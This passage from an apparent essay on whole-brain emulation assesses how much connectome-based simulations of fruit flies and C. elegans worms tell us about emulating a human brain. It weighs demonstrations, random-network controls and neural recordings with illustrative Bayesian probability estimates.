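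These results should raise the probability of X for a forecaster who hasn't yet taken them into account, but X concerns everything a brain does, and the tests covered only short pathways for feeding and grooming. Identical simple neurons might be good enough for those pathways but not for the rest of the brain. If the results had an 80 per cent chance of occurring if X is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false, they would raise the probability of X from 40 to 57 per cent and that of a human emulation from 13.2 to 18 per cent. The 80 and 40 per cent figures are guesses, but the gap between them should be much larger than it would be for a video of a walking fly.

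### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He listed only four ingredients: the map of connections, their strengths, the distinction between excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the leaky integrate-and-fire model. He thought the result showed how much information the wiring captures, "which is great for the feasibility of full emulation". He was thus treating success with a simpler system as evidence that a harder one is feasible.

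Two days later, Eon Systems described the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain was the 2024 model, and Philip Shiu now worked for Eon. The body was NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints, which other researchers had published. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passed information from the body to the brain and back.

| Behaviour | What activated the brain model | Which neurons controlled the body |
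|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Taste neurons, when a leg or the proboscis touched food | MN9 |
| Grooming | Touch neurons in the antennae, when virtual dust built up | Neurons from the brain that trigger antennal grooming |
| Walking and turning | Mainly taste cues | One neuron type for speed and two for steering |

Separate programs, already trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The brain model only sent them signals from a few neurons, which Eon compared to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons would affect the movement. The company also added a model of the fly's visual system, but described its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did.

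Eon's technical post was far more cautious than Andregg's announcement. In it, Eon warned readers not to treat the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes Shiu as saying it is fair to call this "not a full blown copy of a fly". He would have preferred to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

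The company did not publish a scientific paper with its announcement. It released the code for the brain model, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the code was based on the 2024 paper. The accuracy figures also seem to come from that paper. The 91 per cent is the accuracy on the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested before the model had a body. An earlier announcement, quoted by Human Progress, gave an accuracy of 95 per cent for the model without a body, which matches the screen of 106 cell types. A forecaster who updates on the 2024 results and then on the "91%" fly would be counting the same experiments twice.

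The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video depends little on the brain model, because it would look much the same if three rules replaced the connectome: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The researchers who built NeuroMechFly had already released a video of similar behaviour produced without a connectome. Eon's system also did not simulate the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, whose roughly 15,000 neurons turn the brain's commands into movements in a living fly.

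Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the virtual world may have been so simple that there was only one sensible thing to do at each moment. A body that can already balance and walk can also turn badly timed signals into convincing steps, which hides the brain model's mistakes.

Eon showed that the published parts could run together in a continuous loop. This is useful engineering, and it may slightly raise estimates of the field's ability. But it adds almost nothing to the 2024 experiments as evidence about X. Those experiments had already shown that sugar made MN9 fire in the model, and the walking came from elsewhere.

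### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bingni Brunton and colleagues released *The digital sphinx*, their walking fly with a worm's brain. They built it in four steps:

1. They simulated the worm's 302 neurons, taking the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and its sign from the chemical that the sending neuron releases.
2. They took readings from 148 sensors in a simulated fly's body, which reported the angles and movements of its legs and body, and fed random mixtures of them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons.
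3. They connected the worm's motor neurons to an artificial neural network, the decoder, which drove 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.
4. They trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, until the legs moved like those of real walking flies.

Everything the system learned about walking was in the decoder, because Brunton and colleagues never trained the worm's connections or the random mixtures. The worm's nervous system only had to produce activity varied enough for the decoder to use.

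A wrong brain model can therefore produce the right behaviour if another part of the system learns to compensate, so realistic walking may be almost as likely with a badly wrong model as with a correct one. This is how a demonstration could have an 85 per cent chance of working even if X is false.

The sphinx only approximates Eon's system. Eon selected a few neurons by hand and connected them to existing walking programs, whereas Brunton and colleagues trained a decoder on the worm's activity. One reviewer for the journal eLife pointed out that Eon had disclosed so little about its methods that Brunton and colleagues had to choose their own task and design. But in both systems, the ability to walk came from outside the connectome.

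The reviewers also found gaps in the argument of *The digital sphinx*. Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, but they didn't test this. The first reviewer asked them to try a random network, a shuffled worm connectome or some other simple system. The second noted that worms move by rhythmic bending, so the decoder may have used real circuits for producing rhythms. If so, the worm's wiring contributed something, and the model is less meaningless than its makers claimed.

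The third reviewer suspected that the trick might work less well for behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. The reviewer also asked how the researchers could have known their model was useless if they hadn't built it to be absurd. If it had contained a fly's brain with sensible connections to the senses, the same video might have persuaded them. Watching video of the finished animal can't settle that question, but testing altered versions of the model can help.

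### Does the fly's wiring beat random wiring?

One such test is to replace the connectome with a random network and repeat the demonstration. If the random network does just as well, the demonstration didn't depend on the details of the wiring.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues ran this kind of control experiment in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). They built a network with the connections of the fly's brain and trained it to control a simulated fly, first by imitating an existing controller and then by reinforcement learning. They gave three other networks the same training: a randomly rewired connectome, in which each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections; a completely random network of the same size; and an ordinary artificial neural network with no biological wiring.

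The table gives the average error in the fly's orientation, in degrees. The second row is for a version of the fly connectome in which every connection had the same strength.

| Network | Slow straight walk | Moderate turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Fly connectome, equal strengths | 4.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Completely random | 12.1 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
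| Ordinary artificial network | 6.8 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The fly connectome did best in every condition. Since the rewired network also had equal strengths, the fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, where the advantage in a sharp turn shrinks from 5.3 degrees to 2.6. The real wiring still had smaller errors, so it does seem to contain something useful for controlling a fly. But the rewired network and the ordinary one also learned to walk and turn, so a video of successful walking would have been weak evidence that the wiring helped. Only the comparison of errors showed that it did.

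Beating a rewired network shows that the wiring matters, but X also requires generic cell properties to be enough. Jin and colleagues gave each neuron its own adjustable settings. When they removed these settings and made all the neurons identical, the error in a sharp turn rose only from 8.3 to 9.2 degrees. This doesn't show that generic cell properties are enough, because training had shaped the rule that the identical neurons followed, whereas generic neurons would use standard values measured in real flies.

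This kind of test can miss large errors in a model, as a difference between two of the models shows. About a quarter of the fly's neurons release glutamate. Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory, while Jin and colleagues treated it as excitatory, so at least one of the two models must have the wrong sign for thousands of neurons. The choice matters in the feeding experiments, where making glutamate excitatory raised the rate of false alarms in Shiu and colleagues' screen from 1 to 16 per cent. Yet the trained network with excitatory glutamate walked better than every alternative it was compared with, so if that sign is wrong, training compensated for the error.

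Other studies from 2026 have found the fly's wiring less impressive. The fly has an internal compass, a ring of neurons that tracks which way it is facing. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes earlier work by Yad, who trained a model with the real wiring of 434 compass neurons to remember a direction. The model did better than 29 of 30 random networks, but it beat only 24 of 30 stricter ones, which kept each neuron's number of connections. If the real wiring had no advantage over the stricter networks, it would rank at least that high about 23 per cent of the time. In a task that required keeping track of turns, all 30 of the stricter networks beat the real wiring.

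The choice of random network can also bias the comparison in favour of random wiring. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) follows up an experiment in which random networks evolved better behaviour than a compressed fly connectome. In the fly, signals about smell pass through several synapses before they reach the neurons that control movement. The usual shuffling methods connected about a tenth of the smell output directly to those neurons, which gave the random networks a shortcut. The result of the comparison changed when the researchers used random networks without this shortcut.

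Poor controls can also make the connectome seem more important than it is. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) examined a model of the fly's visual system whose real wiring seemed to have an advantage. The results changed substantially when the researchers used a stricter random network and gave the networks the same starting point for training. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) explains what each kind of control can establish. Beating a completely random network shows only that the connectome isn't random. Researchers can show that the exact placement of synapses matters only if the connectome also differs from networks that keep each neuron's number of connections and the strengths of its outputs. In the larval fly, those coarse features governed the brain's overall response, while the exact wiring governed how inputs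 travelled through it.

### Flies that play video games

The next wave of demonstrations began when Google and the Janelia research campus released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the map on 3 September 2026. Unlike the connectome Eon used, this one includes the ventral nerve cord, so a simulation could in principle send signals through the fly's own movement circuits instead of passing them to a walking program.

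Within days, programmers were showing the fly brain playing video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* mentions Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault also found demonstrations of it playing Minecraft and Beat Saber, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency. Most of the demonstrations whose source code he could find didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement.

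The Beat Saber player had trained on a single piece of music and couldn't play others. According to its creator, it made little use of its visual input. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as Brunton and colleagues had done with the worm, or adjusted the connectome's own connections until it could do the task. Mineault enjoyed these projects but thought the connectome was irrelevant to them. He considers a working loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

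When many such demonstrations share the same methods, those after the first add very little evidence. Suppose ten of them work, and each had a 90 per cent chance of working if X is true and an 85 per cent chance if it is false. If their results were independent given whether X is true, together they would raise the probability of X from 40 to 54 per cent. But the September projects used the same connectome and often the same trick of training another network to do the work. After the first one succeeded, people should have expected the other nine to succeed too, whether or not X is true.

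### Tests that could tell the difference

A demonstration is strong evidence for X when it would probably have failed if X were false. The next table compares the walking fly with three harder tests, using illustrative probabilities.

| Result | Chance if X is true | Chance if X is false | P(H) after success | P(H) after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated fly walks, with trained helper programs | 90% | 85% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
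| The real wiring beats strict random controls | 80% | 50% | 16.5% | 7.9% |
| An untrained model predicts the effects of many new interventions | 60% | 15% | 22.4% | 8.7% |
| Activity across most of the model's brain matches recordings | 50% | 5% | 26.3% | 9.3% |

The walking fly is the most likely of the four to succeed, but its success would be the least informative. Passing the third test would raise the probability of a human emulation as much as a faithful worm emulation would, because the likelihood ratio is 4 in both cases.

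Researchers can run random-network controls on a computer with the model they already have. To make the comparison fair, they should choose the controls before seeing the results, train the random networks for the same amount as the original, and preserve features such as each neuron's number of connections. Even then, success is fairly likely if X is false, because wiring can matter a great deal in a brain whose cells are not generic.

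Researchers can silence or activate a neuron in the model, record the predicted effect, and then repeat the intervention in a living animal. Success on this test is harder to fake, because a decoder trained only to reproduce normal walking has no particular reason to be right about a fly with one type of neuron switched off. The 2024 screen was a test of this kind. A larger version could cover behaviour that depends on hunger or recent experience, where a model that treats neurons as identical is more likely to go wrong. It should include many interventions that change behaviour, so that nobody can score well by always predicting no effect.

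A third approach is to compare the model's activity with recordings from inside a living brain. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that an emulation should earn credit for matching the animal's internal activity, including when the animal is doing nothing in particular, and not for completing a task well. Lappalainen and colleagues have partly done this for the fly's visual system. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, their model's predictions matched real recordings across dozens of experiments. Researchers would have to withhold some recordings until the model was finished, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any data used to build it.

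Learning would be a demanding test, but most current models can't be tested this way. Andregg acknowledged that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories, because its connections never change. If researchers tried to teach it to avoid a smell, it would fail whether X is true or false, so the failure wouldn't be evidence about X. A fair test would need a model whose plasticity rules came from experiments on real synapses.

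Researchers could still look for old memories in a model that can't form new ones. They could train one fly to avoid a smell and another to approach it, map both brains, and build a model of each with the same generic cell properties. Someone who didn't know which fly was which would then try to identify them from how each model responded to the smell. If the wiring held no trace of the training, that person would be right about half the time, and would get ten pairs in a row right about once in 1,000 attempts.

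## What does the long failure to emulate the worm show?

In 1986 biologists published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons. Forty years later, nobody has built a worm model that neuroscientists accept as an emulation. This failure is probably weaker evidence against human emulation than it seems to many people, who reason that a field that can't manage 302 neurons is unlikely to manage 86 billion. In the running example, where X is the claim that wiring plus generic cell properties is enough, a worm failure lowers the probability of a human emulation from 13.2 to 6 per cent. That drop assumes an attempt with an 80 per cent chance of success if X is true, and it is doubtful that anyone has made one.

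### Attempts since the 1990s

In 2011 Kaufman found three worm emulation projects, which he described in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*. In the late 1990s the NemaSys project at the University of Oregon planned to model the whole worm, including its body and every synapse, but Kaufman found no paper about a finished simulation. The Perfect C. elegans Project released an initial report in 1998 and apparently nothing more. Around 2004 a team at Hiroshima University got further, simulating a worm that backed away when poked on the head. The team didn't know how strong the worm's neural connections were, so it used machine learning to find strengths that produced the right movement. Correct behaviour was therefore poor evidence that the model's internal workings were correct, as with the worm's brain that walked in a fly's body.

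In 2014, news stories reported that researchers had uploaded a worm into a robot, using work from OpenWorm, the open-source project that Stephen Larson coordinated. Kaufman replied in *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms* that, as far as he could tell, the robot's programmer had set the strength of every connection to plus one or minus one. Nobody knew how to read the real strengths from a living worm. The robot's connections also never changed, so it couldn't learn, but a real worm can learn to associate a certain temperature with food. Kaufman suggested a better test, much like the one with the two trained flies, in which simulated worms would have to reproduce what the originals had learned.

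The 2021 review *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* found no working simulation that behaved like a worm. Larson had told CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was only 20 to 30 per cent of the way to its goal. The review ended by repeating Kaufman's 2011 judgement that human emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away.

Kaufman estimated that emulating a human would take 250 years, ten times the 25 years he expected for the worm. By 2026, work on the worm had lasted 30 years without success, so the same method gives more than 300 years for a human. The estimate grows by ten years for each further year that the worm is not emulated. The method counts a year in which almost nobody works on the problem the same as a year in which thousands do.

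### A forecast of 99.8 per cent

David Dalrymple, who was starting a worm project called Nemaload at MIT, was among those who answered Kaufman in 2011. He thought the connectome was not much help on its own, and compared it to a circuit diagram that shows the wires but not the symbols for the components. He planned to use optogenetics, a technique for controlling genetically modified neurons with light, to stimulate single neurons thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded.

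He expected to finish in two or three years. When asked for forecasts, he gave a 76 per cent chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8 per cent chance by the start of 2020. No such simulation existed by either date.

Dalrymple left the project in 2012 and later wrote that with a million dollars of seed money he wouldn't have had to cancel it when he did. A simulation required somebody to do the work, so his forecast of 99.8 per cent implied at least that high a chance that somebody would fund the work and finish it. Few scientific projects deserve that much confidence. If he had given his method a 90 per cent chance of working and the funding a 60 per cent chance of lasting, his forecast would have been 54 per cent.

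His project ended before he could test the method properly. His missed deadlines are therefore good evidence that he was overconfident, but weak evidence about whether a worm can be emulated.

### How hard did anyone try?

A failed search is strong evidence that something isn't there only if the search would probably have found it. If you glance at a messy desk and don't see your keys, they may still be there, but if you clear the desk and still don't find them, they are almost certainly somewhere else.

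Let W mean a successful worm emulation by 2026, and suppose that it required an adequate attempt, with enough money and suitable tools. As before, an adequate attempt has an 80 per cent chance of success if X is true and a 20 per cent chance if X is false.

| Chance that anyone made an adequate attempt | Chance of a worm emulation by 2026 | P(H) after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 6.0% |
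| 50% | 22% | 10.6% |
| 25% | 11% | 12.1% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 12.8% |

A success would raise P(H) by 9.2 percentage points in every row, because success is always four times as likely if X is true as if X is false. The expected gain and loss must balance, so a failure lowers P(H) by 9.2 × P(W) / P(not-W) points, where P(W) is the probability that the effort would succeed. When P(W) is small, this is roughly 9.2 × P(W) points.

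The available figures suggest the effort was small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, counting all animals. Larson said in 2011 that government agencies had very little interest in paying for the measurements that worm models needed. OpenWorm's February 2026 roadmap lists five pieces of basic infrastructure it wants in place before further modelling. Together they would take about 133 hours, less than a month of full-time work for one person, and none had a named person in charge.

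For most of those forty years the tools didn't exist, so money alone would not have been enough. Researchers first used optogenetics in worms in 2005. Michael Skuhersky, who works on worm simulation and wrote the Asterisk essay, says that for decades researchers could measure a neuron's electrical properties only by placing an electrode on it by hand, which is feasible for about three neurons at once. Sensitive fluorescent proteins for watching many neurons together became available between 2013 and 2015. An attempt in 1995 would almost certainly have failed even if X were true, so the first 25 years of failure, which discouraged Kaufman in 2011, are almost no evidence about X.

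Failure since about 2015 is stronger evidence than earlier failure, but nobody has yet recorded 90 per cent of a worm's neurons at once. A 10 to 25 per cent chance that anyone has made an adequate attempt seems reasonable, though it is only a guess. On that estimate, the whole forty-year record would lower the probability of a human emulation by about one percentage point or less.

The lack of effort may itself be evidence against human emulation, which would need far more money than emulating a worm. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that funders will ever support emulation on the scale a human brain requires. To keep P(H) at 13.2 per cent, human emulation must then have a 26.4 per cent chance if they will and no chance if they won't. If forty years of neglecting the worm were twice as likely if funders will never provide that support as if they will, the chance that they will falls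 to one third, and P(H) falls to 8.8 per cent. That drop is larger than the one the failure causes through X in every row of the table except the first.

But funders may ignore worms and still pay to simulate human brains. In 2013, soon after Dalrymple gave up for lack of a million dollars, the neuroscientist Henry Markram secured about a billion euros from the European Union for the Human Brain Project, which set out to simulate the human brain. The project didn't reach its original goals, and Skuhersky thinks it left brain simulation with a stigma. So neglect of the worm doesn't reliably predict how much people will spend on the human brain, and a large budget doesn't make an attempt adequate.

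### Small without being simple

A worm has few neurons, but modellers can't treat them as simple switches. Most human neurons communicate by action potentials, brief electrical spikes that either happen or don't. Neuroscientists think only a few of the worm's neurons spike. The rest respond in a graded way, so a small change in voltage can alter the signal they send. The simple model that worked fairly well for feeding and grooming in the fly therefore fits the worm poorly, because in that model each neuron fires when its voltage crosses a threshold.

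It is also hard to determine whether a connection excites or inhibits its target. Many worm neurons send both excitatory and inhibitory signals to the same partner. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD, for example, has the molecular machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but in practice it excites AIY by releasing a different chemical.

Many signals bypass synapses. The worm's genes code for more than 300 neuropeptides, small proteins that can drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of this "wireless" network, which an ordinary connectome doesn't include. The network is densely connected, and some of its hubs are neurons that few researchers have studied.

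Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ from one worm to another, although the same neurons usually touch. The 1986 map combined sections from five animals, including a larva and a male, so it doesn't match the wiring of any single worm.

If missing data caused the failure, what this implies about X depends on which data were missing. If the attempts failed because nobody could measure each synapse in a living worm, X is probably false, at least for worms, but if they failed because nobody had measured standard values for each type of neuron, X could still be true. These two explanations are hard to separate in the worm because it has so few neurons of each type. OpenWorm sorts the 302 neurons into 128 classes, so measuring one neuron of each type would require measuring more than 40 per cent of them. Its roadmap relies on detailed electrical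 measurements from only about 20 neurons.

If X is true, one set of standard values would work for every neuron of a given type. A type can have millions of neurons in the human brain, so this shortcut saves far less work in a worm than it would in a human.

### Stimulating the worm one neuron at a time

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a large part of the experiment Dalrymple had proposed twelve years earlier. The team used worms whose neurons responded to purple light and glowed more brightly when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded the other neurons in its head. They obtained data from 113 worms on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other in 1,310 of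 those pairs, or 6 per cent, by a strict statistical standard.

They then compared the results with a model built from the connectome. The model's connection strengths came from synapse counts, their signs were estimated from gene expression, and the timing was based on common assumptions. The model is therefore close to a direct test of X in the worm, much as the 2024 model was in the fly.

Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, and pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But the model predicted the sizes of the responses poorly. Its R², a common measure of fit, was below 0, which means it did worse than predicting the average response for every pair. When Randi and colleagues adjusted the strengths and signs of the existing connections to fit their measurements, the fit improved but was still poor.

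Part of the reason was signalling outside synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that couldn't properly release neuropeptides and some other chemicals. The connectome model fitted these worms better, though still not well. In 53 pairs, one neuron affected the other in normal worms but not in the mutants, which suggests that these pairs communicate entirely outside synapses. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second, so modellers can't treat them all as a slow background influence.

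The genetic changes made the worms in the experiment crawl at about a fifth of the usual speed or less. Mistaken assumptions in the model could also explain some of the mismatch. However, some findings don't depend on the model. Many pairs of neurons with a direct connection showed no response, and one neuron, RID, strongly affected others to which it had only weak and indirect connections.

Suppose a result this poor had a 30 per cent chance of occurring if X is true of worms and a 70 per cent chance if X is false. The result would then lower the probability of X from 40 to 22 per cent, and that of a human emulation from 13.2 to 8.2 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but the experiment is probably stronger evidence than the forty years of failed attempts, because it could easily have turned out differently.

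The drop is smaller if X could be false of worms and true of humans. With the earlier figures for that possibility, the probability of a human emulation falls only to 10.7 per cent. Randi and colleagues give one reason to take it seriously. Neuropeptides spread by diffusion, which may work especially well in a body as small as a worm's.

Later work on the same data found the connectome more useful for predicting neural activity. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Creamer, Leifer and Pillow fitted a model that allowed connections only where the worm has synapses. They tested it on worms whose recordings they hadn't used for fitting. Its predictions of how neurons would respond were 92 per cent as good as the repeatability of the responses allowed. Models with a shuffled connectome did much worse, and adding connections that the worm doesn't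 have didn't improve the predictions.

This is good evidence that the wiring limits how signals can travel, but it doesn't show that X is true. Creamer and colleagues fitted the connection strengths to recordings of living worms, whereas according to X, standard values would be enough. The fitted strengths may also partly reflect signals that travel outside synapses. If a neuropeptide carries a signal between two neurons that are also linked through a third, a model can reproduce the response by strengthening the connections through the third neuron.

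In *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025), Dvali and colleagues compared the most highly connected group of neurons in the worm's wiring with the most highly connected group in Randi's map of signals. Only one pair of neurons, the left and right AVE, was in both groups. A researcher who used the connectome to find the worm's most influential neurons would therefore miss most of those that matter for signalling.

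### Would the retina be a better test?

Hayworth preferred the retina to the worm partly on the advice of David Hall, who had worked on the original connectome data and thought nobody should simulate the worm with the data then available. Neuroscientists already had good models of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and could often tell from a cell's appearance whether its synapses excite or inhibit other cells.

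Larson replied that worm researchers had names for every cell while retina researchers still argued about cell types, and that genetic changes take months in a mouse but are quick in a worm. He also thought building an incomplete model was useful because it would show biologists exactly which measurements were missing.

They were mainly arguing about which system is easier to emulate, but the two would also provide different evidence. A mammalian retina is more like the rest of a human brain than a worm is. Suppose X has an 88 per cent chance of being true of the whole human brain if it is true of the retina, and an 8 per cent chance if it is false of the retina. Suppose also that a retina emulation has a 95 per cent chance of success if X is true of the retina, and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. The next table compares this with an adequate attempt at the worm, allowing for the possibility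 that X is true of only one species.

| System | P(H) after success | P(H) after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 17.8% | 9.6% |
| Retina | 15.7% | 6.0% |

With these numbers, success with the retina would be weaker evidence than success with the worm, because people would have expected it. Failure with the retina would be much stronger evidence against emulating harder systems than failure with the worm, because it would be hard to blame on the peculiarities of worms. Even success would leave much untested. The retina doesn't form the kind of memories a person would want an emulation to keep, and emulating it wouldn't show that researchers can put together a whole brain.

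### Worm models in 2026

The most complete recent model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates 136 neurons, each divided into many small compartments, and connects them to a soft body with 96 muscles. The body moves through simulated fluid, and what it senses affects the neurons. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do.

Zhao and colleagues checked the electrical behaviour of five model neurons against recordings from real neurons, then used those five to set values for the rest according to their function. They adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, and let each synapse be excitatory or inhibitory regardless of what its chemicals suggest. That resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the model's synapses are right. The model also has only 136 neurons, well short of the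 90 per cent of neurons that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a whole-brain model.

OpenWorm's simulation includes all 302 neurons, but in February 2026 they were still identical. Its standard run covered 15 milliseconds of movement, and the body sent no signals back to the neurons. The roadmap's target dates were September 2026 for giving the neurons 128 distinct types and December for adding touch and neuropeptides.

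Other researchers have chosen smaller problems. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, modelled 15 neurons that help decide whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. They fed the model the recorded activity of 112 other neurons. The model switched between forward and backward states much as real worms do, but Morrison and Young also had to estimate the strengths and signs of its synapses from the recordings. They left out two types of neuron known to play a role in movement because the data didn't include them.

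*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (October 2026) described a worm simulation on a chip designed to imitate neurons. But an ordinary home computer can run a model of 300 neurons, so a lack of computing power isn't what has prevented researchers from emulating the worm.

### The data that a serious attempt would need

Several groups have proposed collecting the missing measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 plan by Haspel and colleagues to stimulate every neuron systematically and work out how each one turns its inputs into outputs. The experiments would take thousands of hours, and Haspel and colleagues haven't published a budget.

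Skuhersky wants to film the whole nervous system in thousands of worms during many kinds of behaviour. A machine-learning method that searches for equations would then estimate the properties of each neuron and the strength of each connection. That amount of data is plausible. In 2024 Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and could predict neural activity about 20 steps (14 seconds) ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, from the rate at which more data improved the predictions, that reaching 180 steps (about two minutes) would take roughly 8,400 worms.

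*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) proposes to go further by combining several kinds of data from the same animals. Researchers would stimulate and record a worm's neurons, then preserve the worm and map its wiring and molecules. To test the resulting model, they could remove the same ion channel (a protein that lets charged atoms through a cell's membrane) from the model and from a living worm, and compare the effects.

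If someone paid for a programme like this, its failure would be much more informative. Given an 80 per cent chance that the attempt was adequate, failure would lower the probability of a human emulation from 13.2 to 8.2 per cent, many times the effect of the record so far. The Allen Institute suggested in May 2026 that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years, so a stronger test may come soon.

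Even a successful worm emulation would be weak evidence for X if researchers achieved it by measuring each neuron individually. But Boyden and Körding's plan could support a different shared assumption, that a detailed enough map of a dead brain's wiring and molecules reveals how its neurons behaved in life. To test this, researchers could learn how wiring and molecules relate to neuron behaviour in one set of worms, predict neuron behaviour in another set from preserved tissue alone, and compare the predictions with recordings from when those worms were alive.

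## Which obstacles do small brains share with the human brain?

Researchers would learn much more about human emulation from emulating a mouse than from emulating a worm or a fly. Nobody can record most of a mouse's neurons, so a team would have to work out how those neurons behave from the structure of the dead brain, as it would for a person. In a worm or a fly, researchers can often measure the living cells.

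Success with a small brain is good evidence that people can overcome an obstacle in the human brain if three conditions hold. The small brain must present the same obstacle. Success must have required overcoming it, by a method that could also work in a human brain. And success must have been in doubt beforehand, because an expected success barely changes the probability. The table gives a rough judgement of how well a faithful emulation of each animal would test six obstacles.

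| Obstacle | Worm | Fly | Mouse | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring function from structure | Slightly | Partly | Well | Researchers can study worm neurons and fly cell types one by one in living animals, but they can record only about 1 per cent of a mouse's neurons at once, and far fewer of a person's. |
| Biological detail | Slightly | Partly | Well | Few worm neurons fire spikes, fly neurons do but form a very different brain, and mice have counterparts of many human brain regions. |
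| Plasticity over hours and days | Partly | Partly | Well | All three animals learn, but a worm lives for about two weeks and a mouse for two or three years. |
| Scanning and proofreading | No | No | Partly | Researchers have already mapped whole worm and fly brains, and a human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse's. |
| Computing | No | No | Slightly | Existing computers can run worm and fly models, and engineers can test human-scale simulations without emulating any animal. |
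| Checking the result | Slightly | Slightly | Partly | In a mouse, as in a person, researchers could compare the model with only a small sample of the brain's activity, but they can intervene far more freely in a mouse. |

### Inferring function from structure

Light scatters so much in brain tissue that microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. The largest recordings cover about a million of its 70 million neurons. In people, researchers have used probes during brain surgery to record up to about 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes. Dead tissue has no such limits, because it keeps still and researchers can take years to image it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that researchers who emulate a large brain will predict its activity mainly from its structure and chemistry, and they call the mouse the "critical test case".

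Some of the best evidence that such predictions can work comes from fly vision. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled about 45,000 neurons that process signals from the fly's eye. They took the connections from electron microscope images and used data on gene activity to decide which synapses excite and which inhibit. The neurons belong to 64 types, and neurons of the same type shared settings, so the model had only 734 adjustable parameters.

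Lappalainen and colleagues set those numbers by training the model to estimate, from frames of a film, which way each part of the scene was moving and how fast, rather than by fitting them to recordings of neurons. They then compared the model's neurons with earlier experimental findings from real flies, and many of the responses matched. Some neurons responded to light and others to darkness, and the cell types known as T4 and T5 responded to movement in particular directions. The model depended heavily on having the right wiring and the right signs for its synapses.

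This is good evidence for part of claim X, that wiring plus generic cell properties is enough, because one set of settings per cell type produced realistic activity. But the settings came from training on a task, and X requires values that researchers have measured in typical cells. Training worked because biologists already knew that this part of the fly's brain detects motion. For most of the human brain, nobody could specify a single task that would determine the settings in the same way.

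It is also unclear how much of the model's success comes from its wiring. *FlyHack* (2026) examines how much explanations drawn from this model change when researchers compare it with different models, intervene in it differently or use another of its trained versions. Its controls compare whole families of models that differ in learned timing, shared settings and training as well as wiring, so they can't isolate the wiring's contribution.

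In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tried to infer function without training a model. From the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system, he predicted that the cells help the fly see shapes, and that each type signals the orientation of what is in front of a small part of the eye. Because he made these predictions from structure, recordings from the cells would be a fair test of them.

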